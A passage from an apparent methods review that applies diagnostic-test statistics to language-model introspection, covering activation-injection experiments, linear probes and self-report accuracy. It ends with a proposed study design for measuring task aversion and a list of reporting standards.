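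d′ can mislead with so few pairs. Gemma-2-9B's d′ of 0.53 over 88 pairs looks like a real ability, but its AUROC was only 0.511. Two "yes" answers on real interventions and none on shams would produce these figures. A share of zero has no finite z-score, so researchers usually replace the zero count with half an observation, and d′ then depends partly on the number of trials. The trained copy of Qwen made no errors, and its d′ of 5.15 would have been 6.58 with ten times as many perfect trials.

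The probe results are also imprecise, because each comes from only 48 held-out examples. The 95% intervals are about 86–99% for the probe on Qwen and 61–85% for the probe on Mistral. Even the perfect scores at later layers are compatible with an error rate of up to 6%.

Ferrara's pooled d′ also depends considerably on how unreadable answers are scored. Mistral failed to give a readable answer more often after an intervention than after a sham, and the main analysis drops pairs with an unreadable answer. Counting unreadable answers as no evidence of a change moves the pooled d′ from 0.004 to −0.122. Neither figure suggests that the models can detect the intervention.

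### Asking where the change was

Later studies avoid the bias towards "yes" by asking the model to locate the injection. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, injected a vector into one of them, and asked the model which one. They also trained a linear probe to answer the same question from the model's activations. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

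| Stage of training | Injection layer | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

The gap Ferrara found between probe and report is therefore not universal. A model can report an injection well at one layer and poorly at another, even when the vector is the same multiple of a typical activation's length (four times in this experiment).

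A probe can also find an injection without the model having learned to represent anything, because the injection leaves a trace that the network's architecture carries forward. The probe located the altered sentence 37.2% of the time in an untrained network, so learned representations need not account for all of its high scores.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used ten positions and allowed the answer "none". On average, three models named the right position in 44% to 66% of injected trials. They correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of untouched trials. But LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy on untouched trials ranged from 97% to 13%, depending on whether the positions were labelled with ordered letters or shuffled digits. The accuracy on injected trials is also somewhat inflated, because Zou and colleagues kept the 300 concepts that each model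 had located best in earlier trials.

They then traced the answer to two groups of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Some heads in the middle layers influence whether the model reports any position, and one or two heads in a later layer help select which one. Macar and colleagues had found a similar arrangement in Gemma-3-27B, where features that respond to an injection suppress other features that produce a default "no". The default comes from the training applied to the finished base model. Before that training, Gemma answered "yes" on about 40% of trials, with or without an injection.

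### Noticing without knowing what

A model that notices an injection may not know its content. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested models that take images and text, and asked them both what they saw and whether there was an injected thought. The first two rows below come from the vision study, with a blank image on injected trials. The last two give the best layer for each rate.

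| Model | Notices the injection | False alarms | Names the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 3 in 972 | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 0 in 151 | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 0 in 30 | 13.9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 31.7% | 0 in 50 | 12.9% |

When Qwen3-235B named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the model detects only that something is unusual and then guesses the concept. If it had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should be related to that concept. In their view, it gets the concept right when the injection pushes the word into its answer.

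Two further experiments support them. When the injection stopped at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less often at later layers. Correct names also appeared later in the answer than wrong ones.

Gemma-3-27B may be different. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave it the same injections but asked only for the first word that came to mind. It then said the exact concept 3.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% when they asked about injected thoughts. A general increase in the model's tendency to say the word therefore doesn't explain most of its correct answers. No other model in the study that could follow the first-word instruction showed the same advantage.

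Lederman and Mahowald also found a bias towards "yes" that had not appeared on unrelated factual questions. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" just as often when they asked whether *another* model had received an injection. Even at a layer where it said "yes" more often about itself, the injected model claimed on 29% of trials to feel that it had hands. Macar and colleagues reply to a simple version of this objection, in which some concept vectors happen to point in a "yes" direction. They found the direction that best separates the concepts Gemma detects from those it misses, and swapped the vectors' components along that direction between the two groups. Detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0% for the concepts Gemma had detected and rose from 8.8% to 34.2% for those it had missed, so this direction accounts for only part of the difference.

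Noticing an injection and naming the injected concept must be scored as separate reports, each with its own error rates. Qwen3-VL-8B's 61.3% is its sensitivity to the presence of an injection, and it would be a serious mistake to use that figure for reports of which concept or emotion is active.

### Obsession by prompt

Singh and colleagues ask whether these reports are about activations. In Lindsey's design, "somebody altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials. Singh and colleagues therefore added "gaslight" trials, in which they leave the activations unaltered but tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept and must bring it up in every reply.

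With only two answers available, Gemma-3-27B never reported an injection on ordinary control trials. It did so on 10.9% of real injections and 48.5% of gaslight trials. The low figure for real injections may partly reflect the injection layer, since Singh and colleagues used layer 8 and Macar and colleagues got their best results at layer 37. Singh and colleagues then added a third answer, for manipulation by the prompt. With one version of the question, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows:

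| What happened | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Gaslight prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model answered "injection" more than twice as often after an injection as after a gaslight prompt, so its answers contain some information about the source. But when it noticed a real injection, it was about as likely to attribute it to the prompt as to the injection. With the other version of the question, it performed near chance.

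Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly counts as introspective access if the anomaly is internal, the report depends on it, and the report isn't a direct translation of the vector into a word. Their task also keeps the text the same on trials with and without an injection. When they put the concept's word into the text instead of injecting its vector, the models rarely picked its position.

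In another experiment, Lindsey found some evidence that models can separate the two sources. Claude models had to name a concept injected over a sentence and copy the sentence, and they did both at rates well above chance. But models do not always separate them. As Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues increased the strength of an injection, the share of trials in which Gemma reported the concept as visible in a blank image rose from 0% to 23% to 51%.

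Whether a "yes" on a gaslight trial is an error depends on how S is defined. If S means that an experimenter altered the activations, "yes" is an error, and Gemma's specificity falls from 100% on ordinary controls to 51.5% on gaslight trials. But if S means that the model is preoccupied with a concept, the prompt may well have produced that state, and "yes" could be correct. The natural states that researchers want to ask about, such as distress during a conversation, also come from text, so gaslight trials may resemble them more closely than injections do.

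### Spiked samples

Medical laboratories create known cases in a similar way. They "spike" a clean sample by adding a measured amount of a virus or protein, then check whether the test finds it. This measures analytical sensitivity, the smallest amount the test can detect. A test that detects very small amounts may still have low diagnostic sensitivity, the share of infected patients who test positive. A swab can miss the virus, the patient may arrive too late, or other substances in a real sample may interfere with the test.

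Injection has the same limitation. The experimenter knows which vector went in, but has to assume that it produces the state it is named after, and Ferrara's later study of pain vectors gives a reason to doubt this. Ferrara steered smaller models along the pain direction while they completed sentences ending in "I feel:". At the standard strength, 9 of 10 completions contained words such as "guilty" or "ashamed". The test also covered other directions and strengths, and none of its 160 completions mentioned physical pain. A model steered this way may therefore have been right not to call the change pain, though it was wrong if it said nothing had changed.

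The timing of the question doesn't explain the missing reports. When Ferrara kept the vector active during the question and the answer, at about the standard strength, the models still named pain in at most 1.9% of trials.

Injected states can also be easier to notice than natural ones. Lindsey warns that injection puts models in a setting unlike anything in training or use. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical rule that reports an alteration whenever the activations are unusually large, which could be very accurate for injections but miss every natural state of normal size. In Ferrara's first study, most models reported a change more often after random disturbances than after the targeted intervention, even though the disturbances were chosen to have a similar effect on the model's output. Their "yes" answers seem to be responses to disruption in general.

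Natural states may also have more competition. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues replaced the blank image with an unrelated object, Gemma's detection rate fell from 44.7% to 15.3%. Suppose that a researcher took these rates as the sensitivity of a similar report, assumed a false alarm rate of 0.3%, and found that the model said "yes" in 9% of ordinary conversations. The estimated prevalence is

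(0.09 − 0.003) / (0.447 − 0.003) = 0.20

with the blank-image rate, and 0.087/0.150 = 0.58 with the other. Specificity can be just as unstable. With a different wording of the instructions, Gemma reported an injected thought on 93% of pictures without any injection, often naming an association such as "loyalty" for a dog. This is the spectrum effect again, and the experimenter's choice of strength, layer and background determines which part of the spectrum the trials cover.

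### Injecting the probe's own direction

Injection can make a probe look accurate by definition. Suppose that a linear probe's score is w · h, where h is the activations and w the probe's weights. Adding a vector v with strength α changes the score at that layer to

w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

If the injected vector v points along the probe's direction w, the probe's score must rise, whatever the probe measures. Suppose scores on trials without an injection have a standard deviation of 1, and the cut-off gives 5% false alarms. An injection that raises every score by 4 will then give the probe a sensitivity of 99%. Even a "wellbeing" probe that detected only the length of the coming answer would reach that sensitivity. The large shifts in probe scores when Martorell and Bianchi steered along their own probes are therefore no evidence that the probes measure feelings.

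A vector from another source gives a fairer test. If its cosine with w were 0.3, an injection of the same size would raise the scores by only 1.2, and the sensitivity would be 33%. This result is still hard to interpret, because a low cosine could mean that the probe is poor, that the new vector is poor, or that they represent different parts of the same state. If the probe and the new vector come from the same kind of instructions, a high cosine could mean that they contain the same error.

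Ferrara's 95.8% avoids this circularity in one respect, because the label records what the experimenter did. But the probe was trained on examples of the intervention, so the figure measures how accurately it detects that intervention. It does not measure the error rates of a probe for pain, belief or wellbeing.

### Shared errors in injected trials

In injected trials, the researcher knows S and can count how often the report and the probe are both wrong. This allows a direct measurement of their conditional covariance, which a latent class model can't provide. The measurement is informative only if the report varies. Qwen always answers "no", so its report has zero covariance with any probe, but this isn't evidence that a more useful report would make independent errors.

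The covariance may also differ for natural states. Suppose half of the natural cases are strong and half are weak, and the report and the probe each detect 90% of the strong cases and 30% of the weak ones. If their errors are independent at each strength, each measure has an overall sensitivity of 60%, and both detect the state in 45% of cases. If their errors were independent over all cases, both would detect it in only 36%, so the covariance is 0.09.

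An experimenter who injects only the strong version would find a sensitivity of 0.90 and a covariance of zero, which would be correct for the injected trials but not for the natural ones. Injecting at several strengths would reveal some of the dependence, but the experimenter would still have to know how common each strength is in ordinary conversations.

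## A study design that combines the methods

The methods described so far have different weaknesses, so a study could use one method's strengths to compensate for another's weaknesses. The design proposed below combines Hui and Walter's model with known-state trials and an input-only predictor, and adds a measure of behaviour. This combination of published methods is untested.

### Seven steps for one state

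Suppose that researchers want to know how accurately a model reports being averse to the task it is working on.

1. Define the state without mentioning either measure. Let S be 1 if, when the model finishes its latest reply, its internal state inclines it to leave the task rather than complete it, whichever way of leaving is on offer. Pepe and Janes asked for a definition of this kind, and Kostoulas, Nielsen and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting guidelines for diagnostic accuracy studies that use Bayesian latent class models*, call it critical.
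2. Read the probe at the end of that reply, before asking anything, because Martorell and Bianchi found that the question itself moves the probe's score. Then make two copies of the conversation. In one, ask the model whether it would have preferred to stop while it was writing the reply.
3. Build at least two sets of prompts in which the state should be more or less common, as Hui and Walter's method requires. Repetitive or hostile tasks could make up 20% of one set and 80% of another, with the same kinds of task in both.
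4. In the second copy, offer to swap the task for another of similar length and record whether the model accepts. Ferrara's steered model, which reported no change but chose differently, shows why behaviour is worth recording.
5. Include trials with a known state. Plunkett and colleagues gave models random preferences by training them on choices that never stated the preference. Researchers could train copies of a model to avoid one harmless topic each, drawn at random. The same task then has S = 1 for one copy and S = 0 for another.
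6. Fit an input-only predictor, like those of Singh and colleagues, to separate conversations, and see how well the text alone predicts each measure. It shouldn't go into the latent class model as another test, because its errors would come from the same text. On the trained copies it should be at chance, since the text is identical.
7. Fix the wording, cut-offs, statistical model and priors before collecting data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic tests, and the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends careful planning before the first measurement.

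A veterinary study is a good model for the first step. *Evaluation of the sensitivity and specificity of three diagnostic tests*, which covers the bacterium *Coxiella burnetii* in cattle and buffaloes, counts an animal as infected if the bacterium ever persisted long enough to cause a detectable immune response, so recovered animals count as cases. The definition of aversion similarly leaves out whether the state feels like anything, and it makes behaviour more relevant than it would be for a mood.

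As part of the last step, researchers should decide which measures may err together based on how the measures work. Gomez-Buendia, Pozo and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of Tests for Diagnosis of Animal Tuberculosis*, reviewed 25 studies containing 71 analyses, 49 of which allowed for dependent errors, mostly between a skin test and a blood test that both detect the same kind of immune response. By contrast, *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients* treats three typhoid tests as independent because they have different targets, although two of them detect antibodies. A report and a probe from one network are closer to the skin and blood tests, so the statistical model should allow for covariance between their errors from the start.

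### How far shared errors can move the estimate

The size of that covariance matters a great deal. Take the two sets of prompts from the earlier example of dependent errors, in which report and probe were equally accurate:

| | Both positive | Report only | Probe only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Set B | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

As calculated earlier, both are positive more often than chance would predict, by 0.1376 in each set, and the independence model attributes all of this excess to the state. If the measures also have a covariance of c, and it is the same whether the state is present or absent, only 0.1376 − c comes from the state. The earlier equation for J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) then becomes

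J² = 4 × (0.1376 − c) + 0.36² = 0.68 − 4c

A researcher can try several values of c and see what each implies. In the table, accuracy is the single value this example uses for the sensitivity and specificity of both measures.

| Assumed covariance | Accuracy | Prevalence in sets A and B | Share of one measure's missed cases that the other also misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.28 and 0.72 | 9% |
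| 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 43% |
| 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 60% |
| 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.10 and 0.90 | 71% |

Every row reproduces all eight cells exactly, so collecting more conversations of the same kind could not show which row is right. The estimated error rate rises from 9% in the first row to 28% in the last.

The data limit the covariance to at most 0.1376. At that value, the state would be absent from all of set A and present in all of set B, and accuracy would be 0.68. A negative covariance could raise accuracy to at most 0.92, because the probability that both measures miss a case can't fall below zero. These limits would be wider if the two measures could differ in accuracy.

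The FDA recommends reporting results under a range of models and assumptions, and a table like this is a simple way to do it. The last column helps readers judge which rows are believable, because someone who knows how a probe was fitted may well have a view on whether it would miss most of the cases that the self-report misses, while few people have an opinion about a covariance of 0.08.

### What 100 known cases add

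Known-state trials can narrow the range. Suppose researchers run 100 trials in which the state is present, and the report is positive in 80. The standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20/100), or 0.04, so the 95% interval for the report's sensitivity runs from about 0.72 to 0.88. That interval rules out independence and leaves covariances from about 0.03 to 0.12.

The researchers can also count the trials in which both measures miss the state. They would expect about 1, 6, 12 or 20 such trials in 100, depending on which of the table's four rows is correct. A count of 12 would be strong evidence against independent errors, but it wouldn't firmly rule out a covariance of 0.04. With 400 known cases, the interval for the report's sensitivity would narrow to 0.76–0.84. To estimate specificity, the researchers would need separate trials in which the state is known to be absent.

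All this assumes that the report and the probe are as accurate on known cases as on natural ones. The FDA guidance suggests applying the reference standard to a random subset of the subjects, which would make the known cases representative, but nobody can look up the true state in a random subset of conversations. Suppose the created aversion is stronger than natural ones, so the report catches it 90% of the time instead of 80%. Putting 0.90 into the equation gives a covariance of 0.01. The researchers would conclude that the report and the probe err almost independently, even though in natural conversations each misses 60% of the cases the other misses.

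*Detecting Leishmania in dogs*, a study of tests for a parasite, says that researchers who infect animals on purpose assume that the procedure works and that no control animal already has a hidden infection. Training a model to have an aversion requires similar assumptions. If training produces the aversion in only 90% of the intended trials, a perfect self-report will appear to have a sensitivity of 0.90. If the original model already dislikes one of the topics, some controls will also have the aversion.

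The offer to swap tasks can show whether the training worked. But the researchers shouldn't use these trials to estimate how accurate the swap is as a measure, because they created the state by training the model's choices. Training also changes the activations that the probe takes as input, so the researchers should check that the probe's scores on unrelated tasks haven't shifted.

### Behaviour as a third measure

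A third measure can help even without known cases if its errors are independent of those of the other two. Suppose that, in the same two sets, the model accepts the swap in 70% of trials with the state and 10% of trials without it, and the true covariance between report and probe is 0.08. The model accepts in 22% of set A and 58% of set B. In each set, the proportion of trials in which report and behaviour are both positive is 0.0576 higher than expected by chance.

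Hui and Walter's method, applied to the report and the behaviour without the probe, gives the true values: prevalences of 0.20 and 0.80, and an accuracy of 0.80 for the report. The state then accounts for 0.0576 of the excess agreement between report and probe, and the remaining 0.08 is their covariance. An independent third measure therefore lets the researchers estimate this covariance instead of assuming it. A little dependence between report and behaviour has a limited effect. If their covariance were 0.02, the estimate of the report's accuracy would be 0.83 instead of 0.80.

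Behavioural measures plausibly err for different reasons than self-reports and probes do. A model may refuse to swap tasks because training has taught it to finish what it starts, or accept because the other task is attractive. But behaviour must also be related to the state being measured, and two studies from 2026 give quite different impressions of how closely models' self-reports and behaviour correspond.

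In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked 25 models to rate themselves on 300 statements about habits such as over-refusing or adding disclaimers. Each model answered every statement 30 times. The answers formed five reliable scales: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts. Three language models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 of them.

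Across the 25 models, self-reports correlated with the human ratings at an average of 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The human raters and the language-model judges agreed much better, at 0.51, so noise in the ratings doesn't explain the result. Guardedness had the most reliable human ratings, yet its correlation with self-reports was −0.14. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but its interval included zero, and self-reported verbosity wasn't clearly related to the number of words the models wrote (0.12).

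This is a serious warning about general self-descriptions, but Contreras compared models on their usual habits, whereas the proposed study compares conversations with one model and concerns its state at a particular moment. A model could be wrong about how cautious it is relative to other models and still report correctly that it wants to stop a task.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) come closer to this comparison in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They tested 11 models on a risky card game, resistance to social pressure, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. They varied the sampling settings and instructions, then calculated correlations within each model. Some questions were about a specific behaviour, such as how carefully the model intended to turn over cards. Others came from the Big Five, a general personality questionnaire.

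When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on the first three tasks. The correlation was 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for social pressure and 0.22 for the card game. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07. On implicit bias, the correlation for the specific questions was −0.59, so models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias tended to show more of it. Correlations also varied widely between models, from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

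The 0.40 may overstate how well the models can report their own states. Their answers were still in view when they did the task, and a model can act consistently with its earlier answers even if they didn't describe any existing state. When the answers and the task were in separate conversations, the relationship held for implicit bias and honesty but broke down for social pressure, where the behaviour wasn't consistent across conversations.

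Copying the conversation, as in the second step, avoids both problems. The model that receives the offer never sees its self-report, but the two copies share everything up to the end of the reply, including the activations. Kocielnik and colleagues used separate conversations that shared only the settings and the system prompt, so a state that arose during one conversation could not carry over to another.

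The proposed question should also be specific, and the researchers should run a pilot to check how strong the relationship is. In the invented example, report and behaviour correlate at about 0.30 in set A. If the correlation were 0.09, their excess agreement would be about 0.017, with a standard error of 0.009 for 500 conversations. Any estimate based on it would be very uncertain.

Another language model's rating of the conversation would be easier to collect than behaviour, but Contreras found that self-reports of responsiveness agreed more with language-model judges than with human raters (correlations of 0.53 and 0.18). Controlling for length and formatting didn't remove the agreement with the judges. The difference between the correlations was significant in a single uncorrected test (p = 0.04), but with 25 models it could still be due to chance. If it is real, self-reports and language-model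 judges share something that human ratings lack, and using a judge as the third measure would make the self-report look more accurate than it is.

### Re-examining only the disagreements

Two shortcuts would take much less work than this design. One is discrepant analysis (called discrepancy analysis earlier), in which researchers retest only the disagreements and then correct the table as if all the other results were right.

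FDA shows what goes wrong with an invented example of 220 people, 51 of whom have the condition. A new test and an older one agree on 211 of them. The researchers give the other nine a perfect test, which supports the new test in eight cases, and revise the table:

| | Before revision | After revision | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the older test, or apparent agreement | 95.9% | 99.5% | |
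| Sensitivity of the new test | | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity of the new test | | 100% | 99.4% |

Both tests were wrong about seven of the 211 people on whom they agreed, including six with the condition, and nobody re-examined those seven. The revision can only move people from disagreement to agreement, so even settling the nine disputed results by coin toss would raise apparent agreement to about 98% on average.

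The bias is larger when the measures share more errors. In set B, where the true covariance is 0.08, the report and the probe disagree in 16% of trials and are both wrong in 12%. If the researchers resolved every disagreement perfectly, the report would appear to have a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.94, although both are 0.80.

Medical researchers still use this practice. In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, researchers retested 62 discrepant results and reported that positive agreement had improved to 95.3%, though 34 of the discrepancies remained unresolved. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes a better procedure. The researchers retested the disputed samples without knowing the original results, reported what they found, and left the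 main table unchanged.

According to the FDA, an unbiased estimate requires a true reference standard and retesting at least some of the cases on which the tests agree. Researchers reading transcripts have no such standard for aversion. They can still learn from the disagreements, for example by noticing that the probe gives false alarms on sarcasm, but they should also read a random sample of the agreements.

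### Declaring the state present by a fixed rule

The other shortcut is a composite reference standard. Researchers might count the state as present if either the probe or the behaviour is positive, then score the report against that result. Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015) examined this "any positive" rule in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*.

The rule misses a case only if every measure misses it, so adding measures raises its sensitivity. But a false positive from any one measure makes the rule give a false positive, so its specificity falls. Suppose each measure has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90, their errors are independent, and the self-report is perfect. The last two columns show the self-report's apparent sensitivity.

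| Measures in the rule | Sensitivity of the rule | Specificity of the rule | Perfect report, prevalence 20% | Perfect report, prevalence 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Two | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Three | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.84 |

Adding measures makes a perfect report look less accurate, and the same report looks far more accurate in one set of prompts than in the other. *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (2018) makes both points about medical tests and attributes the problems to a fixed rule discarding uncertainty. When one positive measure is enough, a trial with one positive measure out of three counts the same as a trial with three. Requiring every measure to be positive causes the opposite problem, because the rule then misses many real cases.

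Shared errors can bring an estimate closer to the truth by partly cancelling another bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an invented example in which a test with a true sensitivity of 80% is compared with a composite of two other tests. Its estimated sensitivity is 52.5% if all errors are independent, but 75.4% if its errors correlate at 0.7 with those of one of the two.

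The rule must also leave out the measure under evaluation, as Umemneku Chikere and colleagues note. If an "any positive" rule included the self-report, every positive report would make the verdict positive, so no report could count as a false alarm and the self-report's apparent specificity would be 100%.

A latent class model uses the same measures but estimates the probability of aversion in each trial instead of giving a yes-or-no classification. *Bayesian latent class analysis produced diagnostic accuracy estimates that were more interpretable*, a study of tuberculosis outside the lungs, checked such probabilities indirectly against treatment, which wasn't one of the tests in the model. The researchers expected patients with a higher estimated probability of disease to be more likely to have received treatment. The proposed study could similarly leave a second behaviour out of the latent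 class model, such as how much effort the language model puts into an optional part of the task. If that behaviour didn't vary with the estimated probability of aversion, the latent class would probably represent something else.

### What to report

Kostoulas and colleagues adapted an existing checklist for diagnostic studies to cases without a perfect reference. Their version, called STARD-BLCM (the last four letters stand for Bayesian latent class models), adds three main requirements. Researchers should define the latent state in terms of what the tests actually detect, describe the model and its assumptions in detail, and justify the priors in both the main analysis and the sensitivity analysis. Kostoulas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 28% of latent class studies did not report checking the assumptions or the fit.

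For the study of aversion, the first requirement means publishing the definition of S, the exact wording of the question, the token and layer at which the researchers read the probe, and the examples they used to fit it. The second means stating, for each pair of measures, whether the statistical model allows dependent errors and why. The third means publishing the source of every prior and the estimates under alternatives, including the table of assumed covariances.

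Gomez-Buendia and colleagues applied the checklist to their 25 tuberculosis studies, which met 81% of the applicable items. Only three studies explained how the sample size was chosen, and seven didn't test how much the priors affected the results. In the studies with informative priors, the posterior distribution for sensitivity typically overlapped the prior by 61%, compared with 30% for specificity. Gomez-Buendia and colleagues took a low overlap to mean that the data had moved the estimate. The overlap is easy to calculate, and reporting it would help readers see which conclusions about a self-report came mostly from the priors.

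The complete counts are at least as useful as the estimates, because other researchers can use them to refit any model. With three yes-or-no measures, that means eight counts for each set of prompts, one for each possible pattern of results. Known-state trials need a separate table. Answers that are neither "yes" nor "no" should stay in the data. FDA suggests calculating the results twice, counting these answers as positive the first time and negative the second. They matter for language models because an intervention can itself make unreadable answers more common, as Ferrara found with Mistral.

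If researchers have only a report and a probe, the FDA advises them to report positive and negative agreement and avoid the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity". In set A, these are the 75% and 88% calculated earlier by scoring the report against the probe. In set B, positive agreement is 88% and negative agreement is 75%, although the report and the probe are just as accurate as in set A.
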